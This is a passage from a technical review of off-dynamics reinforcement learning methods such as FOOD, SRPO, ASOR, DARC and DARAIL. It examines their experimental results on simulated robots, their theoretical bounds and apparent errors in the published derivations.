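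On all seven tasks apart from the pendulum, every version of FOOD did better on average than the source-trained policy. In the Minitaur task, for example, the source motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the source-trained policy exploits this. It earns only 8.9 in the target, where the motor is realistic and the relation is non-linear. The transition version of FOOD earns 17.6 there, and the target-trained policy 27.1. The recordings show which movements the realistic motor can produce, and the penalty discourages those that only the simplified motor allows.

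FOOD also recovered most of the lost performance on the Minitaur with a broken joint. The high scores on the Ant with a broken joint mean less. The source-trained and target-trained policies differ in return by only 1,016, and the source-trained policy's standard deviation is 876, so small changes in return produce large changes in score. The median limits the influence of tasks like this.

FOOD's results usually varied less than those of the source-trained policy. For the HalfCheetah with a broken joint, the standard deviation was 85 for FOOD's transition version and 1,125 for the source-trained policy. The experimental design could explain part of this difference. Daoudi and colleagues trained four source policies and selected the one with the highest source return. If every FOOD run started from that policy, the runs had more in common than four separately trained policies. Selecting by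 source return may also favour a policy that exploits the simulator's errors, since doing so raises that return.

The theory favours the transition version, because a penalty on states leaves out the dynamics term in the bound. The results support only the weaker conclusion that including actions usually helps. The μ and ν versions have almost the same median, and in the preprint, where every method had four seeds, ν scored higher, at 0.40 against 0.37. Averaging the published scores instead of taking the median puts the state version, d, first with 0.35, followed by ν with 0.33 and μ with 0.32, but only because of the pendulum task. Without that task, the averages are 0.26 for d, 0.39 for μ and 0.41 for ν.

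### Why only the state version works on the pendulum

On the pendulum, the state version of FOOD scored −485, close to the target-trained policy's −406. The state-action version scored −2,224 and the transition version −2,327, both below the source-trained policy's −1,964.

Daoudi and colleagues suggest that comparing only states leaves the policy freer to find a better action. This seems reasonable, because the recorded actions come from a policy trained under weaker gravity, and matching them means copying torques that suit the wrong environment. A policy that matches only the angles and speeds can choose different torques. But it still learns them in the simulator, where gravity is weaker, so it isn't obvious why they should work in the target.

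The results with other imitation algorithms don't fit this explanation well either. The three versions of PWIL, which is based on Wasserstein distance, earned between −948 and −980. Their standard deviations were about 800, so some runs probably succeeded and others failed. If freedom to choose actions were the main reason, the state version should also have done better than the other two.

The length of the runs may also matter. Daoudi and colleagues give the pendulum 200 steps in the source and 500 in the target, because the target's stronger gravity makes it take longer to swing up. A swing that takes 100 steps fills half of a source run but only a fifth of a target run. If the discriminator weights all time steps equally, it can distinguish source from target data by how often the pendulum is already upright, even where the dynamics agree.

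The penalty may not have caused the drop below the source-trained policy. The weights tried on the pendulum included zero, which removes the penalty. If the weights were selected by target return, continuing to train in the source without a penalty must have done about as badly as the μ and ν versions, or worse.

### When random noise does better

Policies trained with action noise scored 7,443 on the heavier HalfCheetah and 6,277 with more friction, while the best version of FOOD scored 4,876 and 3,690. On these tasks the robot keeps all its joints, but every step has a slightly different effect. A policy trained with disturbed actions may cope with this better than one that stays close to a few recordings of a robot performing poorly.

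Noise can also greatly reduce the return. For the Ant with a broken joint, the return fell from 5,519 to 3,231 with noise, but rose to 6,145 with the state-action version of FOOD. Daoudi and colleagues tried four noise levels per task and found no clear pattern in which level worked.

Action noise is a demanding baseline for any few-shot method because it needs no target data for training. An engineer could also combine it with FOOD by adding noise to the actions in step 3 and keeping the penalty, although the two are alternatives in the published comparison.

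The recordings alone are not enough to learn a good policy. CQL, trained only on the recordings, scored 41 with the heavier HalfCheetah, while the source-trained policy scored 3,797. FOOD gets most of its skill from the simulator, and the recordings only influence which simulated behaviour it favours.

The results also depend on the imitation algorithm. GAIL gave the best result on seven of the eight tasks, and the transition version of PWIL did best on the other, HalfCheetah with more friction, where it earned 4,227. On the Ant with a broken joint, all three versions of PWIL did worse than the source-trained policy. Daoudi and colleagues wrote their own PWIL code and say they cannot rule out an error in it. They also note that PWIL was designed for a different reinforcement learning algorithm and may not suit PPO.

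### Choosing the weight

The published results use the best penalty weight for each task, chosen from 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 for PPO and from 0, 1, 5 and 10 for A2C. The competing methods had their main settings tuned similarly, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But an engineer with only five target trajectories could not run this search. Daoudi and colleagues say that no accurate method exists for choosing such settings from limited data collected by a different policy, so they presumably chose the weights using returns from the target environment. Testing four weights with five target runs each would add 20 runs to the original five.

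Very low and very high weights can both leave the policy close to the source-trained one, as a low weight did for the HalfCheetah with a broken joint. The most useful weights lie between these extremes.

This range of weights seems fairly wide. On all seven PPO tasks, FOOD did better than the source-trained policy except at some of the extreme weights, 0.5 and 5. Daoudi and colleagues recommend PPO with a weight of about 1, which an engineer could use without searching for one. For someone with few target runs, this result is more useful than the tuned scores.

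They also point out that an excessive weight is easy to detect because it lowers the return in the source, where testing takes little effort. A weight that is too low can't be detected this way because it produces a high source return, as does a policy that exploits the simulator.

### When more recordings make things worse

More trajectories normally give a better estimate of the behaviour that produced them, but if that behaviour is mediocre, the better estimate can lead to a worse policy. Daoudi and colleagues repeated the PPO experiments with 5, 10, 25 and 50 trajectories, excluding runs in which the robot immediately fell. FOOD and DARC were both fairly insensitive to the number of trajectories, but FOOD's returns fell as the number grew for the heavier HalfCheetah and the Ant with a broken leg, and DARC overtook FOOD for the HalfCheetah with more friction.

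Daoudi and colleagues attribute FOOD's decline to trajectories with medium or poor returns, which misguide the penalty. The scores are consistent with this. The two PPO tasks where the state-action version scored lowest are the heavier HalfCheetah and the Ant with a broken leg. On both, the source-trained policy gets about a third of the target-trained policy's return, so even its better runs are far from good.

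But this explanation is incomplete. All the trajectories come from the same policy, so 50 of them should be no worse on average than five. Either the small sets happened to contain unusually good runs, or the larger sets made the discriminator better at enforcing the same mediocre behaviour. In the second case, a noisy penalty helps by leaving the policy more freedom. Daoudi and colleagues could distinguish between the two explanations by training on many different sets of five drawn from the 50 trajectories.

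Collecting more runs from the same policy also adds little information about other behaviors. Fifty recordings of a heavy robot running badly do not show how it would run with a different gait. Ten recordings from each of five policies would show more, and FOOD's outer loop is designed to collect data this way, but the experiments stop after the first round.

### Other uses for the same trajectories

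No independent re-test of FOOD seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for it still comes from its original eight simulated tasks. But recent work has addressed some of the same weaknesses.

*MOBODY* (2025) deals with poor recorded behaviour in a related setting, where the learner has fixed datasets from the source and the target. It also encourages the policy to imitate recorded actions, but instead of keeping or discarding whole trajectories, it gives more weight to individual actions with a high estimated value in the target. On simulated robot tasks, it did better than earlier off-dynamics methods, especially in the harder cases. This weighting would be difficult to use in FOOD, which would have to estimate target values from five trajectories, and it could not recover actions missing from the data.

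Target runs can also correct the model of the environment or the part of the policy that depends on it. *FADA* (2026) uses a few target runs to adapt a humanoid robot's controller, which has a planner and a separate module that generates actions. FADA updates only the action module. One of its baselines uses the same number of target runs to improve predictions of future observations, and two others have no target training. These comparisons test where in a controller a small amount of target data is most useful, but none of the three baselines uses a visitation penalty.

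Daoudi and colleagues regard correcting the simulator as complementary to their method. An engineer could use the five trajectories to correct the simulator, then use them again in the penalty. The corrected simulator would be most reliable near the recorded transitions, and the penalty would discourage the policy from going where there was no data to correct the simulator. They planned to study the combination next.

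All these approaches need some data from the target. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) observes that most methods for handling mismatched dynamics require either interaction with the target or an assumption about the size of the shift. FOOD doesn't assume a shift size, but it needs a source-trained policy that performs well enough in the target to produce trajectories worth staying close to.

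## What happens when the trusted states cannot be reached under the new dynamics?

FOOD's recordings come from the target environment, so the robot can reach the states in them. Good behaviour is often easier to record elsewhere, such as on a lighter robot or a quieter road, but the trusted trajectories may then contain states that the policy can't reach.

Methods that reuse trajectories from one environment in another usually assume that good policies visit similar states, even if they need different actions. The toy robot fits this assumption. Its best gait is long strides in the simulator and short steps on the real robot, but it spends the same share of time in each state in both cases. If the trusted distribution comes from the simulator's best gait, a KL penalty on states is zero for short steps on the real robot and 0.22 nats for long strides, so it favours the better gait. A penalty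 on state-action pairs is still 0.22 nats for long strides but infinite for short steps, because the trusted trajectories contain none.

### Matching states and ignoring actions

Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, found the same pattern in a pendulum. They trained one policy under a gravity of 5 and another under 10. Both mostly kept the pendulum at small angles and low speeds, but used different torques.

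Their method, SRPO, maximises the return while keeping KL(d ‖ ζ) below a limit. Here d is the policy's state distribution and ζ is that of optimal policies in the other environments. The constraint becomes an addition to the reward:

r(s, a) + α log(ζ(s)/d(s))

Samples from ζ are not available, so SRPO approximates them. It ranks the states in each batch of pooled data by their estimated value and labels the top 20% as trusted (50% for datasets that include expert runs). A discriminator then learns to distinguish these states from the rest. The choice of trusted states therefore depends on a value estimate, which may be wrong. The printed algorithm adds the density ratio to the reward, although the derivation uses its logarithm.

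The theory requires the environments to be homomorphous, which means that for every pair of states s and s′

Σₐ P₁(s′ | s, a) > 0 if and only if Σₐ P₂(s′ | s, a) > 0

In words, if some action can lead from s to s′ in one environment, some action can do so in the other. A longer pendulum needs more force to swing upright, but it can still get there. Xue and colleagues prove that the optimal policies in the two environments have identical state distributions if, in addition, the best action beats every alternative by a large enough margin and the reward and dynamics are suitably smooth.

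Adding SRPO to MAPLE, an offline method that infers from recent experience which environment it is in, raised the average normalised score from 0.53 to 0.61. The tests used recorded data from simulated robots with several different dynamics. Including actions in the penalty reduced the score to 0.54, and labelling states at random reduced it to 0.47. In the FOOD experiments, however, including actions usually helped. Those actions were recorded in the target environment, so they at least had the right consequences there.

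### A path that crosses lava

The homomorphous condition fails as soon as an obstacle moves. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, illustrates this with a gridworld. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.02 per step, and stepping into lava ends the episode. One block of lava is always in row 1, and a second is in row 2, 3, 4 or 5. The state consists of the agent's position and a flag for whether lava is one step away.

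When the second block is in row 2, the best path includes position (3, 3) with the flag off, but when the block is in row 4, the best policy cannot visit that state, probably because lava next to that position switches the flag on. A trusted distribution that pools the best paths from different layouts therefore contains states that are useless or harmful in some layouts.

This misleads a policy if, for example, the best path spends 10% of its time on some square in three of the layouts, and the fourth layout has lava there. The pooled distribution gives the square 7.5%. If a policy in the fourth layout visits it 0.1% of the time, SRPO with α = 0.1 adds 0.1 × ln(75), or 0.43, to the reward for being there. That is almost half the reward for reaching the goal, and the bonus grows as the policy gets better at avoiding the lava.

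In the experiment, SRPO barely improved on ordinary PPO. Both did badly when the second block was in row 5, where they treated the squares (5, 4) and (5, 5) as if they were still on the best path. PPO made this mistake without any penalty, so SRPO's penalty did not cause the mistake, though it also failed to correct it.

### Globally accessible states

Xue and colleagues propose to imitate only states that are reachable in every environment under consideration. They call a state globally accessible if, for each environment θ, some policy visits it with positive probability:

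S⁺ = {s : for every θ there is a policy π with d(s) > 0 in θ}

Accessible State Oriented Regularization (ASOR) starts with how often the optimal policy visits each state in a reference environment, drops the states outside S⁺, and rescales the remaining shares to sum to one. For example, if the optimal policy spends 50%, 30% and 20% of its time in three states and the third is unreachable elsewhere, the trusted distribution becomes 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%.

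Under this definition, a state can be accessible without being safe. Xue and colleagues give the example of fast driving, which is safe in light traffic but leads to collisions in dense traffic. A car in dense traffic can still drive fast for a few seconds before it crashes, so high speed by itself remains accessible. A lava square is also accessible if entering it counts as a visit.

Requiring states to be reachable in every environment also leaves fewer states to imitate as the environments become more varied. If each of 20 environments independently has a 10% chance of making a given state unreachable, that state has only a 12% chance of being reachable in all 20 environments.

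### Turning accessibility into a reward

The ratio between the restricted trusted distribution and the policy's distribution is, up to a constant, a product of two factors. One is high for states that optimal policies visit often, and the other is high for states that are accessible across environments. ASOR estimates them separately:

1. It collects a batch of states from the available environments and ranks them by estimated value.
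2. It also ranks them by an estimate of how often policies visit them.
3. States that rank high on both lists form the trusted set, and all the others form the comparison set.
4. A discriminator learns ω(s), the probability that a state belongs to the trusted set.
5. The policy trains on the reward r + α log ω(s).

ASOR's added reward penalizes visits to inaccessible states, although Xue and colleagues describe the method as ignoring them. These states go into the comparison set, so the discriminator gives them a low ω and the policy loses reward for visiting them. The theoretical constraint has the same effect, because it compares all of the policy's visits with a distribution that covers only S⁺. A policy that spends 20% of its time outside S⁺ has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.075 from that distribution. If one layout has a shortcut that the others lack, ASOR therefore discourages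 the agent from taking it. A version that ignored inaccessible states would apply the penalty only at states inside S⁺.

### The cost of a detour

A state may be reachable in both environments but take longer to reach in one of them. Xue and colleagues describe this with two numbers. The second environment is M-R_s accessible from the first if, for every possible transition from s to s′ in the first, the second has a path from s to s′ that takes N ≤ M steps and satisfies

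|(discounted rewards on the detour) + (1 − γᴺ⁻¹) V*(s)| ≤ R_s

V*(s) is the best return from s in the first environment, so the second term is the return lost by arriving late. When M = 1, there are no detours and R_s is 0, so the condition reduces to the homomorphous one.

The plus sign appears to be a mistake, which also occurs in the proof. Rewards earned on a detour reduce the agent's loss, so the formula should subtract them. Suppose γ is 0.99, V* is 0.9, each step gives a reward of −0.02, and a three-step path replaces a single step. The agent loses 0.058, but the printed formula gives 0.022. Xue and colleagues put R_s at 0.03 for the lava world, with M = 3, and the correct value may well be higher.

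### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose all the environments are M-R_s accessible from each other. Suppose also that in every environment the learned policy's state distribution has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most ε from the restricted trusted distribution. Theorem 3.5 then states that

J(π̂) ≥ max over θ of J(π*_θ) − (2R_s + 6λ + 2Rmax ε)/(1 − γ)

J(π̂) is the learned policy's return averaged over the environments, and π*_θ is the optimal policy in environment θ. λ limits how fast the reward can change with the action when s and s′ are fixed, and is not a penalty weight.

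The proof bounds the gap in return between the learned policy and the optimal one in four steps. The best returns in two environments differ by at most (R_s + 2λ)/(1 − γ). Restricting the best policy to accessible states can add up to the same amount again, and reaching the same states with different actions can add up to 2λ/(1 − γ). The remaining divergence accounts for the rest of the gap.

Even if ε and R_s are both zero, the theorem still allows a gap of 6λ/(1 − γ), because matching the states does not determine the actions, and actions can affect the reward directly. In the lava world λ is zero. For the four-legged Ant, whose reward subtracts half the squared action, Xue and colleagues list λ as 0.5 and the maximum reward as 6. At γ = 0.99 the gap is 300, out of a maximum return of 600. But 0.5a² has a slope of 1 at a = 1, so λ should be at least 1. The gap is then at least as large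 as the maximum return, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the Ant.

The last term also needs correcting. Suppose the optimal policy always stays in a state with reward 1, and the learned policy spends 1% of its time in a state with reward −1. At γ = 0.99, the learned policy loses 2, but the divergence is 0.0035, so the theorem bounds the loss at 0.7. The term would be right if ε were a total variation distance, but ε is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the inequality given earlier for transfer bounds gives 2√2 Rmax √ε in place of 2Rmax ε. With γ still 0.99, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, this raises the bound from 2 to 28.

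Xue and colleagues emphasise that their bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), whereas earlier bounds grow with its square. This advantage is smaller than it looks because the quadratic bounds start from an error per step, while ε measures the difference in visits after such errors have accumulated. Daoudi and colleagues' bound on transition visits is linear in 1/(1 − γ) for the same reason. A second theorem covers estimates from m trusted samples and adds an error that shrinks as 1/√m.

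### Experiments with ASOR

In the lava world, ASOR improved on PPO by a large margin. The offline tests used recordings from simulated robots with normal bodies, robots with three times the body mass, and robots in a medium ten times as dense. The table shows normalised scores averaged over four datasets per robot, with four random seeds each. The last three rows show ASOR with one part removed or replaced.

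| Method | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| MAPLE with SRPO | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| MAPLE with ASOR | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| No visit-frequency ranking | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| No value ranking | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

ASOR scored higher than SRPO on nine of the twelve datasets, tied on two and scored lower on one. But the frequency ranking, the part that represents accessibility, made a difference only for Hopper. Without it, ASOR ranks states by value alone, much as SRPO does, yet it scored 0.38 on Hopper while SRPO scored 0.47. Chance or implementation details can evidently produce differences of that size. The penalty weight also matters, since fixing it at 0.1 for all tasks gave an average of 0.34, slightly worse than MAPLE without any penalty.

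In online tests, Xue and colleagues varied the dynamics by changing wind, joint damping and, in the driving simulator MetaDrive, traffic density. They added ASOR to ESCP, a method that infers the current dynamics from recent experience, and the combination did best in every environment. The improvement was marginal for HalfCheetah. They explain that this robot cannot fall over, so a change in dynamics hardly affects which states it can reach. This is better evidence for the role of accessibility than the average scores are, because the theory predicts a small benefit when the reachable states hardly change.

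The largest test used an obstacle-course game with ten maps, in which trampolines, conveyor belts and hammers behave differently from map to map. The average total reward was 0.33 with PPO, 0.34 with SRPO and 0.55 with ASOR, but the standard deviations were around 0.3. The success rate rose only from 36.1% to 38.7%. Unnecessary jumps differed more clearly, falling from 6.4% with PPO to 4.0% with SRPO and 2.9% with ASOR. Jumping is part of the best route on maps with varied heights, but it slows the agent down on flat ones.

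### When the accessibility estimate is wrong

Checking the definition directly would mean searching every environment for a policy that reaches each state, so ASOR uses a state's familiarity as a substitute. In the smaller tasks, several models predict the next state, and their disagreement indicates that a state is rare. In the obstacle-course game, a network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, and its error is larger on states that were rare in its training.

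Frequency in pooled data is an imperfect guide to accessibility. Suppose three environments supply equal amounts of data. One state makes up 10% of the data from the first environment and is unreachable in the other two, while another makes up 2% in all three. Only the second state is globally accessible, but the first has the higher pooled share, 3.3% compared with 2%. ASOR could then reward the policy for seeking a state it can't reach, which is the error it was meant to prevent. Computing the frequency separately in each environment and taking the minimum would avoid this particular mistake.

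The opposite error is to reject accessible states because little data covers them. In the lava world, the models disagreed more about states far from the start. Goals are usually far from the start too, so the ranking may exclude some of the most useful states, especially early in training. The environment's own reward can still lead the agent to those states, but the added reward then counteracts that reward.

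### Demonstrations that the learner cannot copy

Infeasible demonstrations do more damage in pure imitation, because the learner has no environment reward. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) describes an expert that crosses a grid diagonally and a learner that can only move horizontally and vertically. The learner can visit every square on the expert's path but cannot reproduce any of the expert's transitions. A discriminator that compares transitions can therefore distinguish the learner from the expert perfectly, which causes the saturation described earlier.

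Performance can fall sharply when the trusted states cannot be reached. In *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), a version of GAIL that uses only states scored 5,974 on HalfCheetah under the expert's dynamics and 923 at a higher density. The score of the paper's method, I2L, fell only from 5,240 to 3,975. I2L imitates the learner's trajectories that come closest to the expert's states, so everything it copies is feasible under the new dynamics.

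Gangwani and colleagues train an intermediate policy called the advisor. From each expert state, the advisor picks the action whose outcome is closest to the expert's next state, using a score that falls smoothly with distance. The learner then imitates the advisor, which has the same dynamics as the learner. With double the body mass, the HalfCheetah learner reached 57% of the expert's return, compared with 19% for the advisor, which had learned what to do in expert states but not how to get back to them. Neither this method nor its baselines made much progress on an Ant in half gravity or a humanoid with twice the mass.

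Another approach is to give the learner more time to reach a trusted state. HIDIL, the method in *Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Jiang, Pang and Yu, 2020), accepts a detour if it leads to an expert-like state within five steps. It copies the current state into the simulator, runs a policy there for five steps and selects the most expert-like state as a goal. A second model, trained on ten expert trajectories, chooses the action for reaching that goal in the target environment. HIDIL averaged 78.1% of the expert's score across changes in gravity, friction and density, compared with 64.8% for a one-step version. The target environments were simulated, and the average excludes those where the expert did badly.

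Another option is to filter the demonstrations before imitating them. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a method by Cao and Sadigh in which a model predicts which action would produce each demonstrated transition, or outputs "None" if no action would. The learner then imitates only the demonstrations it can reproduce. According to the survey, such a model can be difficult to learn accurately. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) instead estimates feasibility from the robot's own experience and gives infeasible transitions less influence.

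### How much imitation must lose

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, bound the loss when no available policy can match the expert. With unlimited demonstrations, known dynamics and a finite set of policies, their algorithm's return falls short of the expert's by at most

3/(1 − γ) × min over π of Σ |d_π − d_expert|

where d covers states and actions. The minimum is the distance from the expert to the closest policy that the learner can carry out, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it. If this distance is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall can be as large as 30 out of a maximum return of 100. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives a tight bound for a related method in terms of the mismatch in dynamics, which also indicates how accurate a simulator needs to be.

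Finding the closest policy is also difficult. The algorithm compares every pair of policies, which is impossible with neural networks. Without further assumptions, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, which may be exponential in the length of the task.

A common shortcut is to start training episodes from states in the expert's demonstrations, so that the learner doesn't have to find them by exploration. This wastes effort if the learner can't reach those states. A humanoid might learn to place a ball in a basketball hoop from a starting point near the rim, but be unable to jump that high. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it can be better to start from states in recordings of the same robot's mediocre runs, if those runs cover the states visited by the best policy the robot can carry out. The expert's demonstrations still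 define the reward.

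## Is it better to penalise the transitions that differ between source and target?

Staying close to trusted trajectories helps little when the recorded behaviour is poor or the policy cannot reproduce it. An engineer can instead lower the reward for each simulated transition that would be unlikely in the target environment. DARC, one of FOOD's competitors, uses this method, which does not require the policy to imitate recorded behaviour.

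### A correction for each transition

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, derive DARC from a KL divergence between whole trajectories. They define an ideal distribution p, in which a trajectory τ is likely if the target dynamics permit it and its total reward is high:

p(τ) ∝ ρ(s₀) × Π P_t(s′ | s, a) × exp(Σ r(s, a))

Here ρ is the start distribution, P_t and P_s are the transition probabilities in the target and the source, and the product and sum run over the steps of the trajectory. In the source, a policy π produces trajectories with probability

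q(τ) = ρ(s₀) × Π P_s(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

In KL(q ‖ p) the start probabilities cancel, which leaves an average over the policy's source trajectories:

KL(q ‖ p) = −E[Σ (r(s, a) + Δr(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s))] + constant

Δr(s, a, s′) = log P_t(s′ | s, a) − log P_s(s′ | s, a)

Minimising this divergence therefore means maximising the ordinary reward plus the correction Δr, with an entropy bonus, −log π, that encourages varied actions. The correction is zero where the dynamics agree and negative for transitions that are more likely in the source. The derivation fixes the correction's weight at 1, but its effect depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the correction is a tenth as large relative to the reward.

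A long stride keeps the toy robot upright with probability 7/8 in the simulator and 1/2 on the real robot. When it does, Δr is ln(0.5/0.875) = −0.56, and the reward falls from 1 to 0.44. A long stride that ends in a slip gets a bonus of ln(0.5/0.125) = 1.39, because slips are more common on the real robot. The average correction in the simulator is −0.32 for a long stride and −0.13 for a short step. Without the entropy bonus, the corrected returns are 2.73 for long strides and 2.83 for short steps, so DARC picks short steps, which work better on the real robot.

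A visitation penalty could not do this when the recordings contained only long strides. But DARC also needs target samples of both gaits, because without them its estimate for short steps would be a guess.

The two kinds of penalty are closely related. For KL divergence, the penalty on transitions splits into two terms:

KL(ν_s ‖ ν_t of π₀) = KL(μ_s ‖ μ_t of π₀) + E[KL(P_s ‖ P_t)]

where π₀ is the policy that made the target recordings and the average is over the new policy's visits in the source. The term in μ pulls the policy towards the recorded states and actions. DARC drops that term and keeps the one for the dynamics, which is the average of −Δr.

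### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

DARC estimates Δr without a model of either environment. A transition classifier estimates the odds that (s, a, s′) came from the target, and a state-action classifier estimates the same odds from (s, a) alone. By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log odds(target | s, a, s′) − log odds(target | s, a)

Suppose the data contain 1,000 long strides from the simulator, of which 875 kept the robot upright, and 100 from the real robot, of which 50 did. For a stride that keeps the robot upright, the transition classifier should give odds of 50/875, and the state-action classifier should give odds of 100/1,000. Subtracting the logarithm of the second from that of the first gives −0.56, as before. The transition classifier alone would give −2.86, mostly because the simulator supplied ten times as many strides.

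Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC did considerably worse without the state-action classifier. They also had to add random noise to the classifiers' inputs, probably because the classifiers otherwise overfitted the small target sample. Unlike FOOD, their version of DARC keeps collecting target data during training, at a rate of one target transition for every ten source transitions.

*DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifiers with a diffusion model, which generates a next state by gradually removing noise. It estimates the mismatch from how this process differs between source and target, then uses the estimate to modify the reward or to select data.

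### What DARC assumes

DARC's objective is equivalent to a constrained problem. The policy maximises its return in the source, including the entropy bonus, subject to

E[Σ KL(P_s(· | s, a) ‖ P_t(· | s, a))] ≤ ε

for some ε. In other words, the policy may exploit the simulator's errors only up to a total of ε nats per trajectory.

Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the best target policy's returns in the source and target differ by at most 2Rmax√(ε/2), where Rmax is now the largest return of any trajectory. They conclude that DARC's policy falls short of the best target return by at most 4Rmax√(ε/2). This follows because DARC's policy does at least as well in the source as any other policy that meets the constraint, and moving from source to target changes the return of DARC's policy and of the best target policy by at most 2Rmax√(ε/2) each.

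The proof needs a stronger assumption than the stated one. It requires the best target policy to meet the constraint. Equal returns in the two environments don't ensure this, because a policy can earn them through quite different transitions. The guarantee is also weak over long trajectories. If returns lie between 0 and Rmax, it is informative only when ε is below 1/8 nats, which over 1,000 steps is an average of 0.000125 nats per step.

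DARC also assumes that every transition possible in the target is possible in the source. The toy robot example violates this assumption, because short steps never cause a slip in the simulator. DARC still ranks the gaits correctly in this example, but its policy is not trained to recover from such slips.

### Broken joints and heavier bodies

These assumptions fit well when a joint works in the source but is disabled in the target. Any simulated movement that uses the joint receives a large penalty. If the policy commands no torque at that joint, the two environments behave identically and the penalty disappears. The best target policy does not use the joint either, so it does equally well in the source.

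Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots with broken joints and on a HalfCheetah with an obstacle behind it. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of training in the target, using a tenth to a fifth as much target experience. Ordinary fine-tuning in the target did about as well on two of the tasks.

They also recorded the correction on one of the broken robots. While it was left out of training, it became steadily more negative as the policy came to rely on the joint. Once it was included, it rose to about zero.

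In another test, a simulated humanoid received no task reward. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, but target episodes ended when the humanoid fell. DARC taught it to stay standing for nearly the whole episode, because it could not continue after a fall in the target.

A small mismatch everywhere is harder, because no policy can avoid it. The wheeled robot averages 1.00 metres per second in the simulator and 0.99 on the hardware, with normally distributed variation. The average penalty is 0.01²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.005 nats per step if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 nats if it is 0.001. Eysenbach and colleagues say DARC's main limitation is that it needs a sufficiently random source, and they suggest adding noise to the simulator.

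If the average penalty is the same for every action and episodes have a fixed length, the penalty doesn't change which policy is best, so DARC produces the same policy as ordinary source training. If a fall ends the episode, a constant penalty makes falling more attractive. The same torque accelerates a heavier body less, so the mismatch, and with it the penalty, grows with the force the robot uses. DARC may therefore favour gentle movements even if vigorous ones work better in the target.

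### Imitating DARC's trajectories

DARC tries to make the policy's source trajectories resemble good target trajectories, but it then runs the same policy in the target, where the same actions can have different results. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) show how much this can reduce performance. They reverse the fault, so that a joint is frozen in the source and works in the target. The best target policy uses that joint and does badly in the source, contrary to DARC's assumption.

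Guo and colleagues say that DARC's policy learns arbitrary commands for the frozen joint, which do harm once the joint works. An accurate correction should discourage those commands, because they would move the joint in the target, making the simulated outcome unlikely there. Classifier errors therefore probably cause part of the performance loss. A larger weight on the correction usually narrowed the gap between source and target performance, but it also lowered the target return.

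Their remedy, DARAIL, keeps DARC's trajectories and learns new actions to reproduce them:

1. It trains a policy with DARC and records 20 of its trajectories in the source.
2. It trains a discriminator to distinguish these trajectories from those of a new policy, using only pairs of successive states. Copying the actions would simply reproduce DARC's policy.
3. It trains the new policy in the source, with weights that correct for the target dynamics.

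Let w = P_t/P_s, which DARC's classifiers estimate as exp(Δr), and let h be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the new policy. The reward can be written as

w r + (1 − w)(−ln h)

The policy receives the task reward where the source and target dynamics agree (w = 1), and the imitation reward where the target would not allow the transition (w near 0). If a transition is more likely in the target, w exceeds 1 and the imitation reward changes sign, which discourages imitation. Guo and colleagues keep w between 0.01 and 100.

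The table shows average returns when a joint is frozen in the source. For Ant and Walker2d, the joint was frozen only 80% of the time, because when it was always frozen, DARC did too badly in the source to be worth imitating.

| Task | DARC in source | DARC in target | DARAIL in target | Trained in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
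| Walker2d | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.7 | −7.2 |

DARAIL recovered most or all of the performance DARC lost when moved to the target. On HalfCheetah, DARC still scored only 4,037 when given as many target steps as DARAIL, so extra target data does not explain the result there. When the joint was broken in the target instead, the two methods performed about equally well.

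With gravity raised by half, DARAIL's advantage was larger still, and it scored 4,409 on Walker2d to DARC's 257. But some of these results may contain reporting errors, since each method's average Ant return is the same under higher gravity as under halved density. DARAIL also did worse than DARC in some tests, such as Ant with half gravity, where it scored 990 in the target and DARC scored 2,058. DARC had scored only 348 in the source, so DARAIL was imitating poor trajectories.

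Guo and colleagues prove an error bound that does not require the best target policy to do well in the source. But the proof assumes that an ideal DARC policy can reproduce the best target trajectories in the source, which is generally impossible if the source robot has a frozen joint.

### When source and target are both fixed datasets

The methods above need a simulator that can run new policies. H2O, which Daoudi and colleagues also tried, combines such a simulator with a fixed target dataset. It uses the classifiers to lower the estimated value of simulated actions whose outcomes differ most from the target's. In cross-domain offline reinforcement learning, the source is also a fixed dataset, typically with a million transitions compared with 5,000 from the target. Recent papers mostly use the ODRL benchmark, which changes the gravity, friction or body shape of simulated robots. Scores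 run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

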